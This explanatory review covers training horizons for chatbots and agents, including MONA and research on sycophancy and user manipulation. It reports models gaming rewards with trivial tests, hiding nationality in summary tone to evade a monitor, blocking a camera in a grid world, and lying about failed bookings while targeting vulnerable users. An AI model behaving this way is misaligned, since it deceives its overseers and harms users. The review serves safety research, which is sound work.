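The training also made the model ask more unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 percent for the original model, but it answered only 72 percent of the clear ones directly, down from 90 percent.

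### Looking ahead with single-turn tools

A chatbot can take the future into account even if its training algorithm handles one reply at a time. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) achieve this with a method called IterPO. They record complete conversations, calculate the discounted return that followed each reply, and train a model to predict it. This prediction is Qπ, the value of a reply if the current policy writes the rest of the conversation. They then use Qπ as the reward model in ordinary single-turn training.

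They proved that if the new policy's replies have at least as high an average Qπ as the old policy's in every state, the new policy does at least as well over whole conversations. But Qπ estimates how well a conversation will go if the old policy writes the remaining replies, so it becomes outdated as the chatbot improves. IterPO therefore collects new conversations and fits Qπ again after each round.

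Jiang and colleagues tested IterPO on six negotiation games in which one copy of a small language model bargained with another. They compared IterPO, with γ = 0.9, to a baseline with γ = 0. The table gives the average discounted return on new scenarios.

| Game | Before training | γ = 0 | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing objects | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
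| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Agreeing a job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Agreeing a joint project | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Looking ahead made little difference in a simple sale, but it helped in several games with more to trade. In two of them, the IterPO model learned to give way on issues that were worth less to it in return for gains on others. The rewards came from the terms of the final deal, not from human judgments, so the experiment shows the benefit of a longer horizon when the score is reliable.

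### When the simulated user is wrong

CollabLLM looks ahead by having a language model play the user, and the chatbot may learn to please this simulated user instead of real ones. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise identical assistants with different simulators. One simulator was a language model told to act like a user, and another was the same model after further training on what people had written in real chatbot conversations.

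The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulator. But it scored 72.9 with the more realistic simulator, while the assistant trained with the realistic simulator scored 82.5 there. In a study, 283 participants preferred the role-play-trained assistant to the untrained one in 50.6 percent of comparisons, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the realistic simulator to the untrained one in 58.1 percent.

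Using a larger model as the realistic simulator significantly improved the assistant, but using one as the role-player did not. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently without behaving more like a person. Wu and colleagues also used a role-playing simulator, yet their users were more satisfied. The two studies used different assistants, rewards and rating methods, so we can't tell from them when role-playing is good enough.

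*MIMESIS* (October 2026) describes training an assistant on rewards for complete conversations with a learned simulator, which stays fixed while the assistant changes. This gives the assistant a stable target, but the simulator may become less realistic as the assistant starts to behave in ways that the people in the original data never encountered.

A longer horizon also doesn't correct a faulty reward model. Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling chatbot with a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. When they trained the chatbot one reply at a time, its reward score kept rising, but its score on a separate counselling test peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The share of its replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 percent.

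They then let the chatbot write up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient and trained it on the average score. They thought the reward model might penalise repeated phrases once it could see them in the conversation. But the test result again rose and then fell as the reward score kept increasing, and the chatbot still used some of the same tricks, such as asking several questions at once. The chatbot had little to gain from dragging out the conversation, because the reward was an average over at most four replies, so it was exploiting errors in how the reward model scored the replies themselves.

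## Can short-sighted training stop multi-step exploitation of a human judge?

Each trick that Baldo and colleagues' counselling chatbot learned raised its score within a single reply. An agent that plans for future scores can also use an early action to make a later high score easier to get. For example, a student who writes her own exam gets no marks for setting easy questions, but gets more marks when she answers them. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking.

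Developers usually patch an exploit by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward so that it no longer favours the behaviour. This fails if nobody notices. Multi-step strategies are especially hard to notice, because early steps can interfere with the evidence that the judge will use later, or lead to situations that no person has seen before. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to remove the incentive for such strategies even if the judge can't detect them.

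### Two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA choose an action a in state s as follows, where s₁, a₁ and so on are the states and actions that come later:

ordinary: choose the a with the highest r(s, a) + E[γr(s₁, a₁) + γ²r(s₂, a₂) + …]

MONA: choose the a with the highest r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

As before, r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the judge's far-sighted approval. The first formula credits an action with every reward that follows it, including rewards the agent gets by misleading the judge. The second credits it only with its immediate reward and the judge's current approval. A MONA agent can still carry out a long plan, but training encourages only plans whose individual steps look promising to the judge.

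Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how a decision can affect what an agent is rewarded for. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action can affect reward through every later state, so the agent has a reason to control all of them. Under MONA, an action can affect reward only through the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. The agent still has an incentive to influence the judge's present opinion, but not to act now to influence later ones.

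Paul Christiano proposed the idea before MONA, in 2014. His "approval-directed agents" take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly instead of pursuing a goal of their own. Farquhar and colleagues say this proposal had a similar aim to theirs, and they turned that aim into a training method and tested it. MONA also resembles process supervision, in which developers score each step of a solution as well as the final answer. But developers often still add up these scores over the whole task, so an early step can get credit for a later success.

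### Easy tests and hidden nationalities

The first experiment resembles the student's exam. In the first step, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a programming problem and writes ten tests that a correct program should pass. In the second step, it writes the program. A frozen copy of the model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The program's score depends mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passes. This setting represents work that people can't fully check, so they rely on the agent for part of the evaluation.

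The test score counts for a tenth as much as the program score. Suppose thorough tests score 0.9 and trivial ones 0.8, and the program passes six of the ten thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. Leaving out some small penalties, the rewards are:

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Second step | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Total | 0.69 | 1.08 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning compares the totals and favours trivial tests. MONA compares only the first-step values, 0.09 and 0.08, so it favours thorough tests. It then improves the program separately.

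Farquhar and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA ten times each on 649 training problems, using the same scores for both. After about 500 training steps, models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning typically repeated one trivial test ten times and wrote programs that passed it without solving the problem. These models scored higher in training than the MONA models but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers first had to weaken the model, Gemini, by telling it to act as a bad programmer, because it was already so good at these problems that training had little to improve.

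In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, the podcaster Daniel Filan asked Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, why the MONA models avoided trivial tests, since a judge that scores only correctness should score a trivial test as highly as a thorough one. Lindner replied that training with such a judge would at least not push the model towards trivial tests, and that the judge they used probably scored fuller tests higher despite its instructions. The researchers did not try a judge that scored only correctness. MONA's success here may therefore have depended on a judge that did not detect the exploit but scored its first step slightly lower than the alternative.

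In the second experiment, the model decides on invented loan applications. It first summarises an application, then accepts or rejects the applicant using only the summary. The summary is meant to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises any mention or hint of it. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicts the right decision 70 percent of the time and nationality predicts it every time. A right decision earns +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

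Models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored well above 0.4, yet the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. These models had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the models' scores fell sharply, confirming that nationality influenced their decisions. The MONA models scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

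In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the models still hid what they were doing. The penalties may not have taught them to hide it. The researchers suspect that Gemini already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

They also checked whether the exploit needed two steps. Early in training, an untrained copy of Gemini could use the summaries nearly as well as the model being trained, so the exploit needed little coordination between the steps. Later, the trained model used its own summaries much better than the untrained copy did, which suggests it had learned to coordinate how it wrote and read them.

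Another experiment, with two agents bidding in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the bidders to collude, but the bidders tried colluding only briefly and then went back to competing, as they did under MONA.

### Blocking the camera

To study longer plans, the researchers used a grid world called Camera Dropbox. The agent gets +1 for each box it pushes into a hole and −0.01 for every step. The designers want it to push in only one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Even if this takes all 50 steps, the agent earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which is more than it could get from one box.

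The researchers took approval from the value function of an agent that always delivers one box and stops. Blocking the camera doesn't help such an agent, so the move earns no extra approval. MONA agents trained with this approval learned to deliver one box, while ordinary reinforcement learning taught agents to block the camera. The researchers also started MONA training with an agent that already exploited the camera every time, and training removed this behavior. MONA therefore does more than make agents less likely to discover the exploit.

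Farquhar and colleagues then varied how many steps ahead the agent planned. Agents that planned beyond a certain horizon blocked the camera. This horizon was longer when the exploit required more boxes, and so more steps. Random errors in the approval narrowed the safe range of horizons, because agents had to plan further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, some horizons produced good behaviour without exploitation. But a designer who doesn't know what exploits exist would have to guess where the safe range ends.

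A longer horizon doesn't always bring a higher return. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead compares 1 with −1 and takes the first path, for a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the second, for a total of −91. The short-sighted agent does better only by luck. Farquhar and colleagues use a similar example to explain why they can't guarantee that MONA prevents every multi-step exploit. A myopic agent could also take the first step of an exploit because that step happened to look good.

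### Why approval has to come before the outcome

To see why this condition matters, suppose the judge lets the agent finish the task, adds up the later rewards and gives the total as approval for the first action:

r_A(s, a) = γr(s₁, a₁) + γ²r(s₂, a₂) + …

Putting this into the MONA objective gives back the ordinary objective, so the agent again has an incentive to set up later rewards.

The same problem can arise less obviously. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and scored the summary by whether the copy made the right decision. The agent could no longer coordinate with its future self, but it still learned to slant its summaries so that nationality influenced the copy's decisions.

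Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The judge predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and whether the action would help.
2. The judge predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next.
3. The judge asks a more powerful forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market.
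4. The judge finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the action by the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the judge scores the action by the result.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, and the judge scores the action by the result.

The sixth method amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often recognise a useful step even if they couldn't complete the plan themselves. They used this kind of approval in their main language-model experiments.

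Their advice on the third method became more cautious. When they announced MONA, Farquhar and colleagues listed prediction markets as an acceptable source of approval. A reader pointed out that traders might correctly predict that an action would lead to a high score without understanding why. The researchers agreed that, in that case, people would no longer understand the agent's strategy. Lindner later told Filan that if people only rate the outcome predicted by a market or a perfect simulator, future reward again affects the agent's present incentives.

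More accurate predictions can make approval less safe. A judge who imagines an action's consequences will probably not think of an unfamiliar exploit, so the exploit's first step earns no extra approval. A perfect simulator would include the exploit in its prediction but show the judge only the attractive result, which could earn the first step extra approval.

The judge can still see some consequences. For an agent that uses a computer, one of the researchers recommended showing the judge what happens immediately after each action. This would help the judge catch simple mistakes, such as clicking the wrong link, without revealing how the whole task turns out.

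### Approval from a learned judge

People can't score every step of a long training run, so developers would probably train a model to give approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried this in a small pilot study. One trained classifier estimated the probability that a move would lead to the intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it would lead to exploitation. Approval was the first probability minus the second.

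| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA with exact approval | MONA with the best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited the camera | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Behaved as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The first two columns come from data that the MONA researchers released, so they are not an independent replication. In the third, the agent never exploited the camera, but it apparently failed the task about 88 percent of the time. Since it could barely deliver one box, it had little chance of delivering two. Heath acknowledges that the approval may have been too weak to teach the agent anything. The agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most configurations just once.

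The classifiers also learned from examples of the exploit, whereas MONA is meant to prevent exploits that nobody has identified. A better test would leave those examples out and train for much longer.

### Good plans that the judge doesn't understand

MONA also discourages excellent plans that the judge can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled top players at first but turned out to be brilliant. A program trained with human approval would have had little reason to learn it.

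Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that Move 37 is the best example. Lee took the move seriously as soon as he saw it, and commentators seemed to understand the idea. People found some of the programs' new opening moves harder to appreciate, but Filan thinks looking about ten moves ahead is often enough to see their value. A game typically lasts about 200 moves.

How much performance MONA gives up depends on how much easier it is to recognise a good action than to think of one. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if approval accurately measures the return an expert would get by taking over after the agent's action, MONA does at least as well as the expert on the task's reward. The agent can always choose the action the expert would choose, and sometimes it can find a better one. Lindner compares this to supervising students, who sometimes propose excellent research that Lindner would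 not have thought of.

The experiments can't show how much performance agents lose when trained with MONA. The researchers chose tasks in which the additional reward came from exploits, so MONA's lower measured reward came with better behaviour. None of the tasks was designed to include a good plan that the judge couldn't understand. Filan suggests training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgments and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur, which would measure the loss more directly.

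### Exploits that fit inside one step

MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take only one step. In the programming experiment, models sometimes wrote programs that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. They argue that single-step exploits are easier to detect and fix, because an agent has fewer options in one step than in ten. But this is true only if the steps are short. If a designer treats a whole day's work as one step, MONA doesn't protect against a plan that starts in the morning and earns its reward in the afternoon.

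Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as the judge can evaluate accurately. Lindner adds that each step should be too short for the agent to cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. For a research agent, this might mean judging its approach after an hour instead of its final result after a day. More capable agents would need shorter steps, because they can do more in an hour.

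Developers need other methods to address exploits within a single step. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) proposes improving a model's written instructions instead of retraining the model. One language model repeatedly revises the instructions for another, keeping revisions that raise the second model's score. If the scoring rewards an exploit, the instructions often end up describing it in plain language, so a person can delete that part.

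Biddulph, who also worked on MONA, and Carroll tested this in three settings, using a language model to delete the exploit from the instructions. In one setting, the scoring rewarded a model for giving a wrong answer if the question hinted at it. The deletions reduced exploitation and improved the models' scores on what the researchers wanted. However, the researchers told the deleting model which exploit to remove, and in most runs they had asked the revising model to look for exploits. A developer who doesn't suspect an exploit might get worse results.

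### A judge who sees half of the plan

In 2020 Richard Ngo argued that even myopic training can reward a long-term exploit if the judge imagines the future an action leads to and misjudges it. In Filan's version, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The judge imagines a finished book that sells well but doesn't realise that it will be propaganda for AI. The judge therefore approves of the paragraph, and even a greedy agent learns to take the first step of the exploit.

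Filan points out that a judge who knows more isn't always safer. A judge who sees no connection between an action and a later reward has no reason to approve of the action, and one who understands the whole exploit will disapprove. But a judge who foresees the reward without seeing how the agent will get it may approve. For example, a judge might approve an agent's proposal for a complicated company structure because they correctly expect it to be profitable, without realising that the profits will come from dishonest dealings.

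Lindner accepts that such a strategy could score well under MONA, but thinks training is unlikely to find it because the early steps of an exploit usually look strange for the task. The judge would normally prefer something else, even without knowing what is wrong. This reply is plausible for the exploits in the MONA experiments, but less convincing for a company structure, where the first step might look like an ordinary business decision.

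The kind of mistake the judge makes also matters. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers added random errors to the approval. Lindner describes these as fairly harmless because they don't consistently favour any strategy. But a person who makes the same mistake every time could keep rewarding the first step of an exploit, and experiments with random errors don't show how well MONA would work with such a judge.

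Some judges may be poor at predicting which work will turn out well. An agent trained on their judgments would often miss good plans, even if it never exploited the judges.

An agent might also have goals that its training never rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent could choose an action now that commits it to pursuing those goals later. MONA would not reward this action, but would not necessarily prevent it.

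### Longer exploits in 2026

In early 2025, the MONA researchers advised developers not to use the method on the systems of the time, because they saw little serious reward hacking and thought people could still detect and patch it. That reasoning is now weaker. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that exploits have become more complex and take more steps. In one evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to try to reveal the hidden tests for its task. This fits the multi-step pattern, because an early submission could help a later one score well.

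*Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports exploit rates from 0 to 13.9 percent among 13 models on multi-step tasks. These results don't show which training method would have prevented the exploits. Rogero's review of remedies includes tests that are harder to exploit and monitoring of models' written reasoning, but does not mention myopic training.

Lindner told Filan that the follow-up he most wanted was a realistic demonstration of MONA, but the core team has moved on to other work. Heath's pilot is much smaller than the original experiments, and no larger test seems to have appeared by late 2026. Lindner regards chatbot training that scores one reply at a time as almost MONA already, but the method has not been tested on agents that carry out long tasks when neither the judge nor the developer knows the exploits in advance.

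## Does greedy use stop an agent from flattering or influencing its trainer?

If training a chatbot one reply at a time is almost MONA, as Lindner says, the chatbot should have little incentive to win over a user now to get better ratings later. But it can still flatter the user in the reply the user is about to rate.

An agent can end up with approval it doesn't deserve in at least three ways:

- **Flattery:** one response wins undeserved approval at once, as when a dog gets a biscuit by looking sad.
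- **Cultivation:** the agent gives up some approval now to change the person, so that later approval comes more easily. A dog would be doing this if it skipped its tricks, and the biscuits, to spend a week making its owner more lenient.
- **Unplanned influence:** the person changes although the agent never looks ahead. An owner may grow lenient just from living with a dog. A breeder who keeps whichever dogs have the happiest owners may also end up with a breed that makes owners lenient.

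A discount factor of zero removes the agent's incentive to cultivate its trainer, because it gets no credit for later approval. A zero discount does nothing about flattery, and it doesn't reliably prevent unplanned influence.

### Flattery in a single reply

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after finishing its release. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which roughly means telling users what they want to hear.

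According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains the model on several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher overall (0.74 to 0.66) if user ratings make up a fifth of the total, but the flattering answer scores higher (0.75 to 0.65) if they make up half. The user's high rating comes in the same step as the flattery, so a chatbot trained at γ = 0 still has the full incentive to flatter.

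We can't tell how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. The company described its assessment as early.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, while some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. Asking users whether they like a model is a poor check on flattery if people tend to approve of models that flatter them.

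A chatbot can also exploit users' ratings without flattering anyone. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to earn "love" reactions, which users often give at the end of a conversation. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2.8 percent in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes said goodbye for no reason, turn after turn.

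### How common is sycophancy now?

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy with three tests. The first counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disputes it, and the second counts how often it echoes the user's opinions on subjects such as politics. The third checks whether the model protects the user's self-image too much.

*FIGS* (2026) measures sycophancy in multi-turn conversations. In 100 scenarios, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was sycophantic 38 to 42 percent of the time, GLM 5.3 57 to 64 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 67 to 72 percent. Each range covers runs with three different simulated users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a study of personal advice in which AI systems validated users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical.

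However, simulated users may not behave enough like real ones for such tests. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that models are more sycophantic than the people they talk to, and that each side's sycophancy tends to encourage the other's. Simulated users, by contrast, were more sycophantic than the models, and the models responded with less sycophancy. The three simulators in *FIGS* agreed closely, but all three were language models, so their agreement doesn't rule this problem out.

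These figures show that sycophancy is common, but not what causes it. *Position* (2026) attributes sycophancy to short-horizon preference signals, arguing that training reinforces whatever feels supportive in the moment, even when it harms the user's longer-term interests. On this view, sycophancy results from greedy use of a short-sighted judge's feedback.

### Training a chatbot on users' ratings

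In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far a chatbot would go to please its users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to avoid harm. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. To imitate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the researchers trained the chatbot in each round towards its replies in the top-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from those in the bottom sixteenth.

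| Setting | Turns | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 1 | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage the wish |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |
| Booking tickets | 2 | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success, change the subject or talk the user out of booking |
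| Advice about a risky action | 2 | The user taking the action and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, the chatbot praised a pharmacist's plan to take medicine from work and sell it to pay for gambling.

Most real users would not reward such advice, so the researchers also trained chatbots on mixed groups of users in the therapy setting. Even when only 2 percent of users gave exploitable feedback, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their harmful wishes, while treating everyone else properly. In this experiment, it could use notes describing these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to target the exploitable users even faster.

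This targeting doesn't require planning. The state includes what the chatbot knows about the user, so a greedy agent can learn to flatter one person and be honest with another, just as it can learn to turn left in one place and right in another.

### Fixes that partly failed

Williams and colleagues added standard safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. They did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem was solved. Without the safety examples, training on exploitable feedback often had no effect on these scores, and it had none when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable.

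The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations in which it judged the chatbot's behaviour harmful. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. With the filter, the chatbot in the booking task stopped lying about bookings but instead learned to discourage people from making them, which is harder to detect.

The study shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen with real people. The researchers designed the simulated users to give feedback that the agent could exploit, and they acknowledge that some details were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always failed.

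### One turn or two?

Williams and colleagues trained their chatbot to maximize ratings over the whole conversation. In the therapy and political settings, however, the chatbot wrote only one reply, so it had no later rating to plan for. Its behavior in those settings was flattery, and setting γ to 0 would not change it.

The advice setting rewards influence across turns. The chatbot's first reply affects whether the user takes the risky action, and a user who enjoys the action may rate the next reply more highly. Because the first reply gets credit for that later rating, training can teach the chatbot to encourage the action. The booking setting also has two turns, but a false report of success can earn a good rating immediately, so even a greedy chatbot could learn to lie.

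The researchers did not train a γ = 0 version in the advice setting, so we don't know how much of the manipulation depended on looking ahead. In exploratory runs, they tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. But training was unstable at those lengths, and they suspect their method didn't optimise well enough over long conversations, so the result is not evidence that long horizons are safe.

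A longer conversation can also help a chatbot that doesn't plan, by giving it more information about the user. When the researchers made vulnerable users hard to recognise, the chatbot struggled to identify them in one turn but had no trouble in two. An experiment that compares short and long conversations would therefore not separate the effect of planning from the effect of this extra information.

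### How a greedy learner can start to invest

Setting γ to 0 doesn't always make a learner behave greedily. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can change the data they will see later. A news recommender, for example, can improve its predictions by learning what its readers like or by making the readers more predictable. The incentive to change readers is "hidden" if the learner would not learn to pursue it more often than chance, however long it trained. Setting γ to 0 is one way to try to hide it.

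To check whether this works, Krueger and colleagues built a game in which an agent plays against its past self. At each step it can defect or cooperate. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1, so it is an investment, like using a turn to win a trainer's goodwill.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
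| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

A planning agent should cooperate if γ is above 0.5, because the reward of 1 it gains next time is then worth more than the 0.5 it gives up now. A greedy agent should always defect, so defecting passes this test. Ordinary learners with γ = 0 almost always passed.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often failed the test. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −0.5, so selection favours cooperators even though each learner's own updates push it to defect. A company could create the same selection pressure by training each version of a chatbot greedily, then keeping the version with the most satisfied users after a month.

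Selection can reveal the incentive even if it happens after every step. An agent that usually cooperates has probably just cooperated, so it tends to be in a better position when selection happens.

Some learners failed without any selection. Q-learning with γ = 0 keeps an average value for each action, and in this game it doesn't observe its previous action. When it repeats an action for a while, most cooperative moves earn 0 because they follow cooperation, and most defections earn −0.5 because they follow defection. The learner can therefore attribute the benefit of its earlier cooperation to cooperating now. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time.

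To fix this, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited the next learner to arrive. This "context swapping" reduced cooperation to nearly normal levels in most versions of the game, but cooperation still reached 20 percent in some.

It did not work well in a simulation of news recommendation. Showing readers a type of article always increased their interest in it, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Every recommender therefore changed its readers, whether or not it had an incentive to. Selecting among 20 recommenders made their predictions more accurate, but also made readers' interests drift faster and further. Removing the incentive to influence people doesn't prevent influence that happens as a side effect.

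### Should the earlier or the later person judge?

The experiments so far assume that we can recognise bad influence. But if an agent changes what a person wants, the person may come to approve of the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If his recommender shows him some anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. Bob rates the first recommendation −100 and each later one +100.

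Whether the recommender should convert Bob depends on whose ratings count:

- **Bob at each moment:** three recommendations total −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so a recommender that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. One that looks only at the first rating will not.
- **Bob at the start:** the recommender will leave him alone. But if he already believes in conspiracies when training starts, it will try to keep him that way, even if he later changes his mind.
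- **Bob at the end:** the recommender will convert him even with a horizon of one step, because he gives his rating after he has changed.

Even in greedy use (γ = 0), a response can influence the rating the person is about to give. Carroll and colleagues compare this to ordinary chatbot training, where people judge a reply after reading it. A reply can therefore earn a better rating by sounding authoritative or hiding information. Farquhar and colleagues tried to avoid a similar problem by requiring approval before the outcome, but the judge still has to read the proposal and could be influenced by it.

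Always trusting the earlier self isn't a general solution either. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that follows his original wish will encourage him to become a poet, and to remain one even after he comes to hate it.

Carroll and colleagues also explain why researchers disagree about whether short horizons are safer. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, and it leaves the agent less time to make up for reward it gives up early. But it also makes the agent ignore long-term harm. Clickbait gets more clicks today but damages readers' trust, so a greedy recommender will choose it, while a far-sighted one may not. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

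OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives a similar diagnosis of the 2025 update. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This could discourage flattery that users later regret, but it could also reward a chatbot for making its users easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues proved a similar result for a simplified setting in which the agent can permanently change a person. If the changed person would give higher average ratings than the original ever could, a recommender with a long enough horizon will make the change.

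They compared eight possible objectives, including the greedy one, and found serious weaknesses in all of them. The most cautious allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing, so in Bob's case the agent can only do nothing.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences compared with a baseline, such as the influence of a human tutor. This would allow some influence, but someone would have to choose the baseline and measure the shift.

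### Changing only the horizon

In a simulation in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a Q-learning recommender consistently learned to polarise users with its early political recommendations so that later ones would succeed more often. This is cultivation, but only a comparison with shorter horizons can show how much planning an agent needs before it does this.

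Several experiments from 2026 study the horizon, but mostly to improve performance. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) varies how many turns an emotional-support chatbot looks ahead in training. Two turns worked best. Shorter horizons can miss delayed effects on the user, and longer ones add noise. The comparison measures support quality, not whether the chatbot exploited its users.

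*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) reports that a recommender trained on the return from whole sessions had better long-term results than models trained to predict users' next actions. The recommender differed from those models in training method as well as horizon, so the improvement may not come from planning alone.

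Baldo and colleagues kept the same reward model when they lengthened their counselling chatbot's conversations, but the chatbot gave only four replies to a simulated patient, which left it little time to build up influence.

The clearest comparison comes from a theoretical model in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026), in which an adviser earns approval in every round. The adviser can give the most helpful answer or send a message that makes the person more reliant on the adviser. The second option lowers approval now by an amount c, but a reliant person questions later answers less and approves of them more.

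In Oberman's example, c is 0.1. The first such message raises reliance from 0 to 1 percent, which adds 0.01 to the approval in every later round. If reliance never fades, the message pays for itself when

0.01 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.01 × γ/(1 − γ) > 0.1

This is true only if γ is above about 0.909. Later messages add less because there is less independence left to lose, so even a patient adviser eventually stops sending them.

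| γ | Later approval gained from the first message | Does it cover the cost of 0.1? | Reliance at which the adviser stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | never starts |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | no | never starts |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | yes | about 47% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | yes | about 90% |

The feedback rule is the same in every row, so the difference comes entirely from planning. The length of the relationship also matters. At γ = 0.95, if the person's reliance returns to zero after each session, the first message gains about 0.097 in a 15-round session and 0.102 in a 16-round session. The adviser therefore builds reliance in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round ones.

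Oberman notes that resetting the relationship removes the adviser's incentive but doesn't undo harm already done. Resetting also doesn't limit influence within a session, for example if the person already trusts the adviser when it starts. The model leaves out changes in what the person wants, which were the problem with Bob. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison with real people.

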